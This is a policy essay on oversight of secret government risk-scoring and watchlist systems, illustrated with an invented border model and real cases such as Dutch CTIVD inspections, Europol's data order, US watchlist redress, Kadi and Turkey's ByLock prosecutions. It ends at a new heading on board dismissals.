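To test for the meal effect, the inspector could invent 500 passengers and run each one through Beacon twice, changing only the meal. If the halal versions scored higher, she would have found the fault without seeing any real names. But she would only run this test if she already suspected that meals mattered. With access to the model itself, she could rank all the inputs by how much they change the score, and notice one she had not suspected. She would also need to confirm that the agency had given her the version it uses, for example by comparing the hashes of the two copies.

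Access to documents is the cheapest level of access and the easiest to make routine. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use in an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. An inspector could learn from such a dossier that Beacon's model changed in March and ask why. Caputo also wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards. Such deference would be dangerous in Beacon's case, because its strike rule would pass an audit of its accuracy.

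None of the five levels of access would expose the informant's lie. Someone would have to check outside the system whether the shopkeeper was in his shop that month. The strike rule is plain from the documents, so an inspector who reads them lacks only the authority to object. A less candid agency could leave the rule out of its documents and instead label past strikers as terrorists in the training data. Only the deepest level of access would then reveal it.

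### Inspectors inside the Dutch and Norwegian services

The Netherlands gives its inspectors unusually wide access. A committee, the CTIVD, oversees the general intelligence service (AIVD) and its military counterpart (MIVD). According to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the committee has direct access to all relevant information and systems. Staff of the services must answer its questions, under oath if necessary, and it can bring in outside experts.

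In June 2026 the CTIVD completed an investigation of bulk datasets, large collections of personal data in which most of the people are not, and never will be, under investigation. Some run to millions of rows, and one holds airline passenger data. For the CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), inspectors searched the systems of the two services, the AIVD and MIVD, questioned staff and followed a sample of datasets, chosen by risk, through the stages of their use. The services must restrict the more intrusive datasets to authorised teams. Inspectors found several cases in which staff had access to restricted data without permission or after their permission had ended, and the CTIVD called these cases unlawful.

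The inspectors also found that the logs recorded who had searched for what, but often not enough to establish whether that person had been entitled to do so at the time. Authorisation rules change and staff move between departments, so a reviewer looking back might see an ordinary search by a named analyst and be unable to tell whether it was permitted. Recording the permission that applied at the time of each search would solve this. The Dutch interior and defence ministers (2026) promised to extend the logging, but warned that the changes would take time and that the level of detail would depend on what was technically feasible. The problem is not new. DutchNews.nl's *Watchdog says security services risk breaking phone tap laws* (2018) reported the CTIVD's complaint that it could not supervise the services effectively because the services lacked compulsory internal controls.

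Even with this much access, the inspectors depended partly on the services' honesty. The services themselves had discovered and reported most of the incidents of unauthorised access. The services also rely on employees to say when a new dataset might count as bulk. If nobody does, the dataset gets none of the special safeguards, and an inspector who samples the official list will not find it.

Some departments had deliberately kept large datasets outside the safeguards to support tasks such as improving models and applications. The CTIVD found no legal basis for this. The ministers agreed, and added that these datasets contain mostly technical data and that intelligence teams cannot use them in bulk. *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, concludes that the services appear to be training their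 own AI on people's data. That is a plausible reading of "improving models", though the phrase could also cover simpler statistical software. In September 2025, the CTIVD announced a study of the services' AI. It will first map how they use AI and what the risks are, then decide whether to examine the legality of those uses.

The most relevant Dutch finding on repression concerns the pandemic. A parliamentary inquiry asked the CTIVD whether the services had targeted critics of the government's coronavirus policy. The committee found that criticism alone had never led to an investigation, and that every case it examined involved a suspicion of danger, for example because the person's conduct was aimed at violence or spreading hatred. This is much better evidence than a denial from the services, because the committee could check the reasons for investigating each person. But it was applying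 Dutch law, and an equally careful inspection under a more repressive law could have reached the opposite result.

Norway's EOS Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence and security services for parliament, can also search their systems. In 2019 it reported that the police security service had unlawfully collected information about airline passengers. The committee cannot give the services orders, so it depends on parliament and public criticism to change what they do.

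A Dutch dispute shows how much the power to give orders matters. In 2020 the CTIVD's inspectors, who could only advise, recommended that the services destroy several bulk datasets. The government refused, arguing that it had handled the data lawfully and that the datasets were too important to its operations. Bits of Freedom then took the matter to the CTIVD's complaints department, whose decisions are binding. In June 2022 the department published its decision, which required the services to destroy the data.

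### Europol and the law that followed an order

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, could give Europol orders as well as advice. Member states send Europol large datasets from their investigations, which can include data on people with no connection to any crime. Europol's rules allowed it to keep data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects, their contacts and witnesses. The EDPS investigated and admonished Europol in 2020. In January 2022, it announced an order giving Europol six months to sort each new dataset, after which Europol had to delete data on anyone it could not place in a permitted category. Europol had a year to do the same with the data it already held.

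Europol objected that the order would damage its ability to analyse large and complex datasets. The concern was reasonable because investigators may need more than six months to work out who matters in a huge collection of messages.

An amended Europol regulation came into force in June 2022. It allowed Europol to hold unsorted data for 18 months, extendable to three years. Transitional rules also let it keep processing data it had received before the change. The EDPS asked the EU's General Court to annul those rules, but in September 2023 the court dismissed the case as inadmissible, without deciding whether they were lawful.

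The order had almost every feature of a good safeguard, because an outside body had seen the data, judged it against a written rule and issued a binding decision. Lawmakers then changed the rule, which shows that even an inspector with binding powers can only enforce the law as it stands. They made the change openly, and a legislature is entitled to decide that a time limit is too short, so this was not a case of a government hiding abuse. The inspection was still useful, because without it the EU might never have had to decide in public how long Europol could keep data on people linked to no crime.

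### How the FBI finds its own breaches

American reviewers of FBI assessments see much less. An assessment is a preliminary inquiry that an agent can open with an authorised purpose and a clear objective but no particular factual basis for suspicion. Agents may search public records, use informants and watch people in the street. GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026) reports that the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 assessments from 2018 to 2024.

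Between audits, the FBI relies on its staff to report their own breaches of the rules. They reported about 160 substantial breaches in fiscal years 2018 to 2023, fewer than two for every 1,000 assessments. Justice Department lawyers reviewed a sample of 988 cases and found that about 5% lacked a sufficient purpose and about 7% involved methods the rules did not allow.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The sample covered only national-security matters and included tips for which the FBI had never opened an assessment, and the reviewers may have counted less serious breaches. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and FBI officials told GAO that self-reporting probably misses breaches. Agents have little reason to report breaches they commit knowingly, and they do not recognize the ones they commit because they misunderstand a rule.

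The Justice Department's lawyers review about 15 field offices a year, so they visit each office roughly every four years. They sample less than 1% of all assessments. The FBI's inspectors review more, examining all the assessments an office opened during about a year, every four or five years, but they are not outsiders. Suppose an agent in Denver opened an assessment of Dana Ruiz, the charity director who organises protests, a month after the lawyers had left. The lawyers might not return for four years, and might not pick her file when they did.

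One review found two assessments in which agents had investigated people solely because of activity that the First Amendment protects. The reviewers said the FBI should determine whether to destroy the information. Audits are meant to find this kind of abuse, but the sample was too small to show how common it is.

The FBI also made little use of what the reviews found. In 2023, eight of the 15 offices reviewed received the same recommendation about authorised purposes, but the bureau did not pass it on to unreviewed offices. Officials said the reviews had shown no meaningful trends, but the Justice Department gave GAO no analysis to support this. The FBI accepted all three of GAO's recommendations, including one to look for better ways to detect breaches.

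The FBI already marks assessments as sensitive if they involve political or religious organisations, the news media or some academics. One inexpensive option would be for outside reviewers to read all of these each year and sample the rest. They would miss sensitive cases that agents had failed to mark, but searching the case-management system for words such as "protest" or "newspaper" would find some of them.

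The public knows these details partly by luck. GAO marked the report for official use and sent it only to officials with a need to know, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has a copy on its website.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Cryptography offers a way to check some things without letting anyone in. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues proposed that an organisation could commit to a secret decision rule in advance and later prove that it had followed it. For Beacon, the method would work like this:

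1. The agency writes its scoring rule as a computer program. It publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the program without revealing it. If the agency later changes the program, the new one will not match the code.
2. When Beacon scores a passenger, the agency publishes two more commitments, one to the passenger's data and one to the score.
3. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed program, run on the committed data, gives the committed score.
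4. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody learns the program, the data or the score from it.

An agency can prove that a calculation is correct without showing it. In some of the simplest designs, the agency scrambles its working and seals it in two parts, neither of which reveals anything alone. The checker chooses one at random to open. If the agency has cheated, at least one part will expose it, so it has at most an even chance of going undetected. They repeat the test, with the working scrambled afresh each time, and after 20 rounds a cheat has less than one chance in a million of getting through. Modern systems use more efficient mathematics and do not need these repeated exchanges.

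*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle et al., 2018) applies similar tools to surveillance. In its design, judges, investigators and technology companies post cryptographic commitments about secret court orders to a public ledger. They can then prove that their records agree and publish totals, such as the number of orders a court has approved, without revealing who is under surveillance.

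Proofs for machine-learning models take a lot of computation, because the agency has to prove millions or billions of small calculations for every score. The amount of computation needed has fallen quickly. A system called zkGPT, published in 2025, could prove one run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under half a minute. If each proof took one machine 25 seconds, scoring 100 million passengers a year would keep about 80 machines running continuously. A large state could afford that, and a passenger score would normally need a much smaller model. Proving that the agency trained the model on the data it claims to have used takes far more computation, since training repeats the calculation many times.

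The method would catch some serious abuses. If a minister asked the agency to add 50 points to an opposition leader's score, the agency would have to change the committed program, which would be visible, or issue a score it could not prove. But the agency could still stop the opposition leader without using Beacon, just as FBI analysts could read messages through a filter that made no log entry.

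The proof cannot detect false data. If the informant falsely reported that the shopkeeper attended a training camp, the program would still add the points that the rule prescribes, and the proof would still be valid. Requiring each source to sign its data digitally would help a little. An airline's signature could show that nobody had altered the booking, but the informant's signature would only show that the false report came from him.

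The strike rule also passes, because the agency committed to it in advance and applied it to everyone. The proofs would show the public only that the agency had treated every strike organiser alike. The agency could also prove a narrower claim, such as that changing a passenger's recorded religion never changes the score. But that claim would be true of Beacon, because Beacon uses the passenger's meal instead of their recorded religion.

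Proofs would therefore be most useful alongside inspectors. An inspector could read the program, object to the strike rule and the meal effect, and confirm that the program matches the published commitment. The proofs would then let everyone else check that the agency was still using the version she had examined, so she wouldn't need to return every week. The proofs about lists of forbidden files need a similar division of labour.

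### Protecting sources and methods

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to be wary of inspectors. A file may identify an informant whom a terrorist group would kill, and a foreign service may stop sharing intelligence if it thinks outsiders will read it. Someone who knew Beacon's rules could book a trip in a way that avoided a high score. An inspector with live access to everything would also be an attractive target for foreign spies.

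The usual answer is to give a few inspectors security clearance and let them report to everyone else. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, distinguish direct accountability to the public, through transparency, from indirect accountability, through auditors. They argue that both can be valuable, but found that official guidelines on AI were often unclear about what auditors may see and what they should check. These details matter more for a secret system because the public cannot inspect it.

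Inspectors with security clearance could still leak secrets, and each additional person with access adds some risk. People who work for the government also pose this risk. In October 2023 the Dutch authorities arrested two people on suspicion of leaking state secrets they had obtained through their work for the national counter-terrorism coordinator. An agency that trusts hundreds of its own employees with a database therefore needs a specific reason to refuse a handful of inspectors who have passed the same checks.

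The Dutch experience suggests that inspectors can safely publish much of what they find. The services may check the CTIVD's drafts for state secrets, and the committee described some working methods only in general terms. But its public report on bulk datasets includes every unlawful or careless practice the investigation found, and has no secret version or annex. Such openness is not always possible. In 2025 the committee completed a report on how the AIVD had dealt with one man and gave it only to a parliamentary committee, so the public cannot judge whether he was treated properly.

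Agencies can also limit the risk by giving inspectors only the access each question requires. An inspector can use invented passengers to test whether Beacon penalises halal meals, without seeing informants' names. Checking why an officer looked up the journalist requires only the log and one file. Only a few questions, such as whether the shopkeeper really went to a training camp, require an inspector to know who the informant is, and for those a cleared inspector is hardest to replace.

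## Contestability: notice, reasons and correction for the person flagged

Contestability makes use of what flagged people know about their own lives, but they have to learn enough about the accusation to know which papers to look for. If an informant falsely accused a shopkeeper of attending a training camp, the shopkeeper could perhaps clear himself in an afternoon with till receipts and a dentist's bill, provided someone told him which month he was supposed to have been away. An inspector with full clearance might need weeks to find the same papers.

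### Five parts, and what is left without each

To contest a decision fully, a person needs notice of it, reasons for it, a chance to answer, an impartial decision-maker, and correction of errors everywhere the data went. The table shows the shopkeeper's case with these parts removed one at a time.

| Missing part | What is left for the shopkeeper |
|---|---|
| Notice | Officers question him on every trip, but he does not know that there is a decision to challenge, so he never uses the other four parts |
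| Reasons | He knows he is on the list and can swear that he is no terrorist, but he has no idea that the receipts matter |
| A chance to answer | He reads the accusation and finds the receipts, but nobody has to look at them |
| An impartial decision-maker | The officer who recruited the informant reads the receipts and decides that they are forged |
| Correction everywhere | The agency deletes his entry, but a country that received it last year arrests him on holiday |

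Getting no notice is worse than getting a wrong decision. If the officer wrongly calls the receipts forged, the shopkeeper can at least show a court or a newspaper the accusation and his answer, but without notice he has neither to show.

Correction is easy to overlook because it comes after the person has won their challenge. The American watchlist goes in part to thousands of police agencies and about 60 foreign governments, so deleting the central entry is not enough. The Threat Screening Center would also need a record of who received the entry, and would have to ask each recipient to confirm they had deleted it. It cannot force a foreign government to comply. A risk model is even harder to correct. If an agency trained one on the shopkeeper's file as an example of a terrorist, deleting his name from the list does not change the trained model. One such mistake can matter more in a model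 of terrorism, which is often trained on very few past cases, than in a model trained on thousands.

### Why a score may not be a reason

Nadia, the nurse who paid cash for a hurried flight to her father's funeral, would have a different difficulty. Suppose Beacon, the invented border system that sends anyone scoring above 80 for questioning, gives her 87. She asks why, and the agency sends her this list:

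- every passenger starts with 10 points
- paying cash added 25
- booking two days before departure added 22
- a large suitcase for a short stay added 18
- the choice of travel agency added 12

Every item on the list is true, so Nadia gains nothing by checking the facts. She can explain that her father died, but Beacon has no input for a funeral, so her score would still be 87. She could also argue that people who pay cash are no more dangerous than anyone else, but to show that, she would need the records of millions of other passengers, which only the agency has.

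With a more complicated model, several different lists may account for the same score. Suppose paying cash and booking late each add nothing alone but add 47 points together. An explanation tool could assign all 47 points to one of them or split the points evenly, and no fact about Nadia would make one division the correct one. An agency could instead tell her what would have changed the result, for example that she would have scored 40 if she had paid by card. That would show a smuggler how to lower his score without helping Nadia clear her name.

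A flagged person can answer a reason only if it makes a claim about her that might be false, and if disproving it would change the decision. For example, an agency might tell her, "We think you are carrying money to your cousin's armed group." She could respond by opening her suitcase or showing that she has no cousins. A score cannot provide such a claim, but an officer who investigates the case might. An agency could therefore use scores to choose whom to investigate, and base any serious decision on what the officer finds.

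Sometimes the score itself is part of the case against a person, as with the questionnaires Australia uses to keep people in prison after their sentences end. The prisoner then also needs to know how well the tool works, so it mattered that the government withheld a study critical of it from Abdul Nacer Benbrika's lawyers.

### What happens to American complaints

U.S. persons who think the watchlist is causing them trouble at airports or borders can complain to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which deals only with travel. Aleksandr Petrov, the delivery driver whom officials listed over two money transfers, could use it if officers also searched him whenever he flew, but not to contest the refusal of his citizenship application.

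The program would refer his inquiry to the Threat Screening Center, which would consult the agencies that hold information about him. The government would eventually write to Petrov. It might tell him that it had made any necessary changes to his records, but it would not confirm or deny that he was ever on the list. Nobody would have told him about the suspected fundraiser, so he would have no reason to send in the message in which his old neighbour asked for help with a hospital bill.

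GAO counted roughly 20,000 inquiries from U.S. persons between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. Only 289 of them, about 1.5%, were related to the watchlist. Many of the others came from people officers had picked at random.

| Outcome of watchlist-related inquiries | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Not on the list, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
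| Moved to a less restrictive subset | 9 | 3% |
| **Total** | **289** | |

Excluding 21 applicants who were never on the list, officials removed 88 of 268, or about one in three. That rate may not hold for the whole list, because applicants are not a random sample. People apply after something goes wrong on a trip, and those who know they are innocent are probably more willing to write to the government than those planning an attack. These figures are not enough to determine how many of the roughly 6,000 listed Americans are wrongly included. If everyone else belonged on the list, the 88 would be about 1.5% of the total. If the rest resembled the applicants, about 2,000 people should be removed.

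They are also an imprecise measure of mistakes among the people who complained, because some of the 88 may have cut their ties to a suspect after officials listed them. The 171 whose status did not change had argued without seeing the evidence, so the government's decision to keep them listed is weak proof that it was right.

The removals cast doubt on the government's yearly reviews of listed Americans, because 88 people were still on the list when they complained and came off it afterwards. Circumstances may have changed just beforehand for some of them, but probably not for all. GAO also recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center create a process for reviewing its nominations of U.S. persons each year.

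Complaints could take a long time because the agencies had no overall deadline for handling them. By August 2025 the agencies had fully carried out only one of GAO's 24 recommendations, which was for Homeland Security's intelligence office to monitor how quickly it responds to redress requests. The office now aims to respond in 30 or 45 days, depending on priority.

People on the No Fly List can get more than the standard letter. If an airline refuses to let them board and they make an ordinary complaint, they can then ask the government to confirm that they are on the list and, where possible, to say why. They can then submit evidence. If they appeal, the head of the Transportation Security Administration can keep them on the list, remove them, move them to a lower subset or send the case back to the Screening Center. Nine U.S. persons asked for more information in the same 22 months. By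 the end, officials had downgraded one, and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed and stayed on the list. The numbers are too small to give a success rate, but few people seem to get far enough to argue about reasons.

A member of Congress who asks about a constituent's bad experience at an airport will be told to send the constituent to DHS TRIP, and agencies usually refuse freedom-of-information requests about watchlist status. A lawsuit can have more effect. If the plaintiff has also filed a watchlist-related complaint, the Screening Center gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any updates that might affect the plaintiff's status. Petrov might therefore get a quicker review if he could afford a lawyer and sued the government instead of only writing to it.

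### Whether notice warns terrorists

In a January 2025 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended that the government confirm to Americans that they were on the Selectee List, whose members face enhanced airport screening, if officers had repeatedly sent them for extra checks and they had complained. According to Just Security, the board also suggested considering whether lawyers with security clearance could read the classified evidence for their clients. Board member Beth Williams dissented on notice, while another member, Travis LeBlanc, wanted to extend redress to citizens of close allies. President Trump dismissed the board's Democratic members, including LeBlanc, within days of the report, and by April 2026 Williams was the only member left, as Nextgov reported.

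The government's objection that notice would help real terrorists evade investigators is serious, but its strength depends on what the person already knows. A man whom an airline refuses to carry learns a good deal from the refusal. A man on the Selectee List can infer his status from repeated extra screening. If officers picked one passenger in 20 at random, the chance of their picking the same innocent person on four trips in a row would be one in 160,000. A conspirator could work this out, or test his status by buying a few cheap tickets, so an official letter would tell him little more.

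Petrov's case is harder. He is in the default subset, and he might have had no sign that anyone was interested in him before his citizenship application failed. If he was funding terrorists, a letter notifying him could have prompted him to warn the man abroad. Telling him why he is on a list is more dangerous than telling him that he is on it, because a description of a private conversation may identify an informant.

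A sensible compromise would require notice when a person is harmed, but allow it to be delayed. Officials could watch Petrov without telling him, but would have to tell him before or soon after refusing him citizenship, unless a judge agreed that an investigation needed more time. American law already has a similar rule for criminal wiretaps. Investigators must normally inform the person named in the order within 90 days of the surveillance ending, and a judge can postpone the notice for good cause. The rule applies even though some of those people belong to violent gangs that would want to find out who informed on them.

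The government has for years told some Americans whether they are on the No Fly List, so it could test its objection against that experience. GAO's public account gives the reasons for secrecy but no example of someone who used that information to evade investigators. Classified files may contain examples, and an inspector with security clearance could review them and report how often this happens without naming anyone.

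### A removal that did not end the case

Removal from the No Fly List is not always final, because officials can put the person back on substantially the same grounds. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government argued that removing Yonas Fikre from the list should end his lawsuit. Fikre, an American citizen, alleges that two FBI agents told him during a 2009 business trip to Sudan that he was on the list and could not fly home. By his account, they questioned him about his mosque in Portland, Oregon, and offered to help get him off the list if he would inform on other members, but he refused. He says that the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He eventually went to Sweden and filed the lawsuit.

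In 2016 the government told Fikre that it had removed him from the list, and argued that there was nothing left for a court to decide. It later declared that it would not relist him based on "currently available information". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough to end the case. A defendant who stops the disputed conduct must meet a "formidable burden" to show that it will not happen again (Howe, 2024, *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward*). The government had not said what Fikre did to get listed, so it was unclear whether attending the same mosque might get him listed again.

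Without the ruling, an agency could list people on weak grounds, remove the few who sued, and never have a judge examine its reasons. But Fikre won only the right to continue his lawsuit. No court had yet tested his allegations, and Justice Alito wrote separately that the decision did not require the government to disclose classified information to show that a case was over. If agents did make the offer Fikre describes, they were using the lack of ordinary redress to recruit him. He would have had less reason to consider the offer if he had had a quick and fair way to get off the list.

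### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

In October 2001 the UN Security Council's al-Qaeda sanctions committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list, which obliged every member state to freeze his assets. The EU did so by regulation, without giving him the evidence or a hearing. Kadi challenged the regulation, and in 2008 the EU's top court annulled it as it applied to him, holding that even a measure based on a UN decision had to respect his right to be heard and to go to court. The EU then sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, invited his comments and froze his assets again.

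In its second *Kadi* judgment, in 2013, the court found most of those reasons specific enough for Kadi to answer. He had answered them, and the EU had produced no evidence to support them, so the court ruled the renewed freeze unlawful too. One well-supported reason would have been enough to keep him on the list. The court required more than a plausible accusation, although EU institutions had argued that judges should defer to the Security Council.

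The first judgment put pressure on the Security Council, because European governments could not easily obey a UN list that their own courts might strike down. In December 2009 the council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, discusses the case with the listed person and sends the committee a report. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep the name or one refers the case to the Security Council. A single government can therefore no longer keep someone on the list by withholding consent. Kadi came off the list in October 2012 after such a review.

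Most of the requests the office has completed have ended in removal, a better result for applicants than the one in three in the American figures. The comparison is rough, because different people apply and the Ombudsperson asks whether there is a good enough basis for the listing now. A man who left an armed group 15 years ago may therefore succeed even if the original listing was right. Still, applicants to the Ombudsperson know they are on the list, receive at least a summary of the case and can discuss it with someone who did not nominate them. Petrov gets none of these, and neither does a person on one of the many national lists that governments exchange directly, which the Ombudsperson cannot review.

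### Secret evidence and special advocates

The *Kadi* cases did not settle what should happen when a government really cannot show the person the evidence. Britain addresses this problem with special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who read the secret evidence, attend the closed hearing and argue for the person excluded from it. It introduced them in 1997 for immigration cases involving national security and later extended them to other kinds of cases.

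After reading the secret evidence, the special advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the person flagged without the court's permission. Suppose the shopkeeper is given an advocate. He can tell her anything before she reads the evidence, but he doesn't know what would be relevant. She then reads a claim that he was at a training camp in March and wants to ask where he was that month. She isn't allowed to, because the question would reveal the accusation. She can still point out that two reports contradict each other, or that the informant owes the shopkeeper money if the file mentions the debt, but she cannot bring in the receipts.

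The European Court of Human Rights considered this in *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), a case brought by foreign men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. It accepted that some evidence could stay secret if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give his advocate useful instructions. An allegation that a man was at a named camp between stated dates would be specific enough, because he might have an alibi. Two of the applicants, suspected of raising money for terrorists, could see the evidence about the money, but the government withheld the evidence that supposedly linked it to terrorism. The court found that they could not effectively answer the allegations. Petrov would be in the same position if officials showed him his own bank transfers but nothing about the man who received them.

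Later that year Britain's highest court applied the same rule to control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. Ministers then had to disclose the core of the case or drop the order, and they dropped some. This could put the public at risk if one of those men was dangerous, but the alternative was to confine people on accusations they had never been able to answer. British courts have not required this minimum disclosure in every kind of case, so in some a person can still lose without learning the main allegation.

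The American board's idea of cleared lawyers would have the same problem unless the lawyers could tell their clients at least the substance of the accusation. It would also mainly help people who could afford such a lawyer.

### Turkey's ByLock prosecutions

A trial can achieve little when the accused has no useful answer to the main evidence, as happened in Turkey. The government designated the Gülen movement, a religious network, as a terrorist organisation in May 2016 and blamed it for the coup attempt that July. The movement denies involvement. Turkish intelligence obtained data from the servers of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that the authorities said the movement had created for its members. The European Court of Human Rights' press release *Grand Chamber judgment Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) puts the number of users the authorities identified at around 100,000. Identifying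 them required data matching, which does not need AI.

A person accused of using ByLock could dispute whether he had used the app and whether using it made him a terrorist. The first challenge mattered because the list of users contained mistakes. In December 2017, Turkish prosecutors acknowledged that more than 11,000 people had been wrongly linked to ByLock because other apps had redirected their phones to its servers. It is almost impossible for a phone's owner to find such an error without technical help and access to the data.

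Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, had notice, a lawyer and a public trial. But the Turkish courts did not give him the raw data from the ByLock app or respond properly to his request for an independent examination of it. They treated use of the app as enough, in principle, to prove membership of an armed terrorist organisation, without establishing that he had the specific intent the offence required. They also counted his membership of a lawful trade union against him. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the Grand Chamber found violations of his rights to a fair trial and to freedom of association, and of the principle that there can be no punishment without law.

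The Turkish government rejected the ruling. *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling*, an article in the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah, reports that Justice Minister Yılmaz Tunç questioned the court's impartiality. The article also argues that the ruling disregarded evidence tying the ByLock app to the movement. That evidence may well be good, and the European court itself accepted that using ByLock could suggest some connection with the movement. But a connection with a large religious network is not the same as knowingly joining an armed group, and each defendant needed a chance to argue about the difference.

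The court called the problem systemic and told Turkey to address it. About 8,500 similar applications were already waiting. The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe presses Turkey to remedy rights violations in post-coup convictions* (2026) gives the government's own figures on what Turkish courts did next. The center, founded by exiled Turkish journalists, is a strong critic of the government. Four European judgments in 2025 found similar violations for 2,659 applicants. Of these, 1,598 asked for a retrial, and Turkish courts reopened 1,499 cases. By 7 October 2026, 24 of the reopened cases had ended in a final acquittal.

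The figures show that getting a case reopened is much easier than getting it corrected, but they do not show that judges reconvicted nearly everyone, because the other 1,475 cases were still before trial or appeal courts. The Stockholm Center for Freedom reported that a Turkish court convicted Yalçınkaya again in September 2024, a year after the judgment in his favour, although he could still appeal. In December 2026 the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with the European Court's judgments, again called on Turkey to fix the problem.

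The judges may be part of the difficulty. *Türkiye must release Mr Kavala immediately* (2026), a European Court of Human Rights press release about the imprisoned human-rights defender Osman Kavala, describes structural weaknesses that made it easier for the executive to influence politically sensitive cases. It does not examine the ByLock retrials. But a judge who fears what the government will do after an acquittal may convict even a defendant who has seen all the data and has a good answer to it.

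## Independent review: what makes a reviewer independent, and the proposals

Inspectors and commissioners can face the same pressure as a judge who fears the government. Suppose a reviewer discovers that Beacon, the invented border system, adds points when a passenger orders a halal meal. A minister who wanted to bury the finding could replace her, cut her staff, refuse her the test results, classify her report or simply ignore it. Six properties determine how easily the minister could do this:

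- **Appointment:** who chooses the reviewer
- **Removal:** who can dismiss her, and on what grounds
- **Budget:** who decides how much money and staff she has
- **Access:** whether she can see secret files and systems without the agency's consent
- **Freedom to publish:** whether she can tell the public what she found
- **Power to bind:** whether the agency must obey her

Even a fully independent reviewer can be useless if she has no access and nobody has to listen to her. A minister can also appoint a reviewer who has sweeping powers but won't use them.

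### Four national models

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews federal counter-terrorism programmes and advises on new ones. The president appoints its five members, with the Senate's consent, to staggered six-year terms, according to the board's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025*. No more than three may belong to the same party.

In Britain, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister, reads secret material and reports on how the terrorism laws are working. Separate judicial commissioners, who have all held high judicial office, decide whether the intelligence agencies may use their most intrusive powers. A minister's warrant to hack a suspect's phone normally takes effect only once a commissioner has approved it. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to review the refusal, but cannot overrule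 the chief commissioner's decision.

In the Netherlands a three-member committee, the TIB, checks a minister's permission before the intelligence services hack a device or intercept messages. The permission lapses if the TIB finds it unlawful. Since 2024 a temporary law has let ministers appeal against some of these decisions.

Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor examines whether counter-terrorism laws are effective and proportionate. The monitor can summon witnesses and demand documents but does not take up individual complaints.

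| Property | US board | UK reviewer | UK commissioners | Dutch TIB | Australian monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Partial: president, with Senate consent | Weak: Home Secretary | Partial: prime minister, on the recommendation of senior judges and the justice minister | Strong: parliament draws up the shortlist | Partial: government, after consulting the opposition leader |
| Removal | Weak: no explicit protection | Weak: no protection in statute | Strong: normally needs a vote of both Houses | Strong: only on grounds set by law | Strong: only for misbehaviour, incapacity and similar grounds |
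| Budget | Partial: Congress decides | Weak: Home Office pays | Partial: Home Secretary must provide funds | Partial: government proposes, parliament approves | Partial: government proposes, parliament approves |
| Access | Strong | Partial: good in practice, with no power to compel | Strong | Partial: sees the request and can ask questions | Strong |
| Freedom to publish | Partial: agencies can classify details | Partial: minister must give the report to Parliament | Partial: prime minister can remove secrets | Partial: must leave out secrets | Partial: must leave out secrets |
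| Power to bind | None | None | Strong | Strong | None |

None of them fully meets the strict definition of independent review. The commissioners and the TIB come closest.

But the commissioners and the TIB, like the EU supervisor that gave Europol its order, have to apply the law as it stands. The British reviewer and the Australian monitor can object to the law itself, but their governments can ignore them. In 2014 the British reviewer, David Anderson, recommended that an action meant only to "influence" the government should no longer count as terrorism, but the word is still in the Act. In a report published in 2023, the Australian monitor recommended abolishing the orders that keep people such as Abdul Nacer Benbrika in prison after their sentences end.

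A country therefore probably needs both kinds of body. It also needs someone to watch what happens after approval, because a committee that authorises an interception does not see which analyst searches the messages two years later. In the Netherlands, the CTIVD does this.

A government can also weaken a well-protected office by leaving it empty. In 2014 the Australian government proposed to abolish the monitor and left the post vacant for months before dropping the plan. The American board has had vacancies for most of its existence.

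### The American board before 2025

The national commission on the September 2001 attacks recommended giving the government more power to collect and share information, and proposed the board to make sure the government respected civil liberties when it used that power. Congress created the board in 2004 but put it inside the Executive Office of the President. White House officials edited its first report so heavily that one member, Lanny Davis, resigned in protest. In 2007 Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency.

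The new board had no members until 2012. Its best-known work followed Edward Snowden's revelation that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The board examined the classified evidence and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. Other pressures contributed, but few people outside the government could have contradicted the NSA's claims of success with any authority. In a court brief published by the Brennan Center, members of Congress described the board's report as instrumental and argued that they cannot oversee surveillance properly without the board.

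The board needs three members for a quorum. It had no quorum from early 2017 until late 2018, and again for several months from 2021. Both gaps arose without a president dismissing anyone, because members left and nobody had confirmed their successors. The Record reported that without a quorum, the board cannot open or close projects, although its staff can continue work it has already approved.

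### The dismissals and the lawsuit

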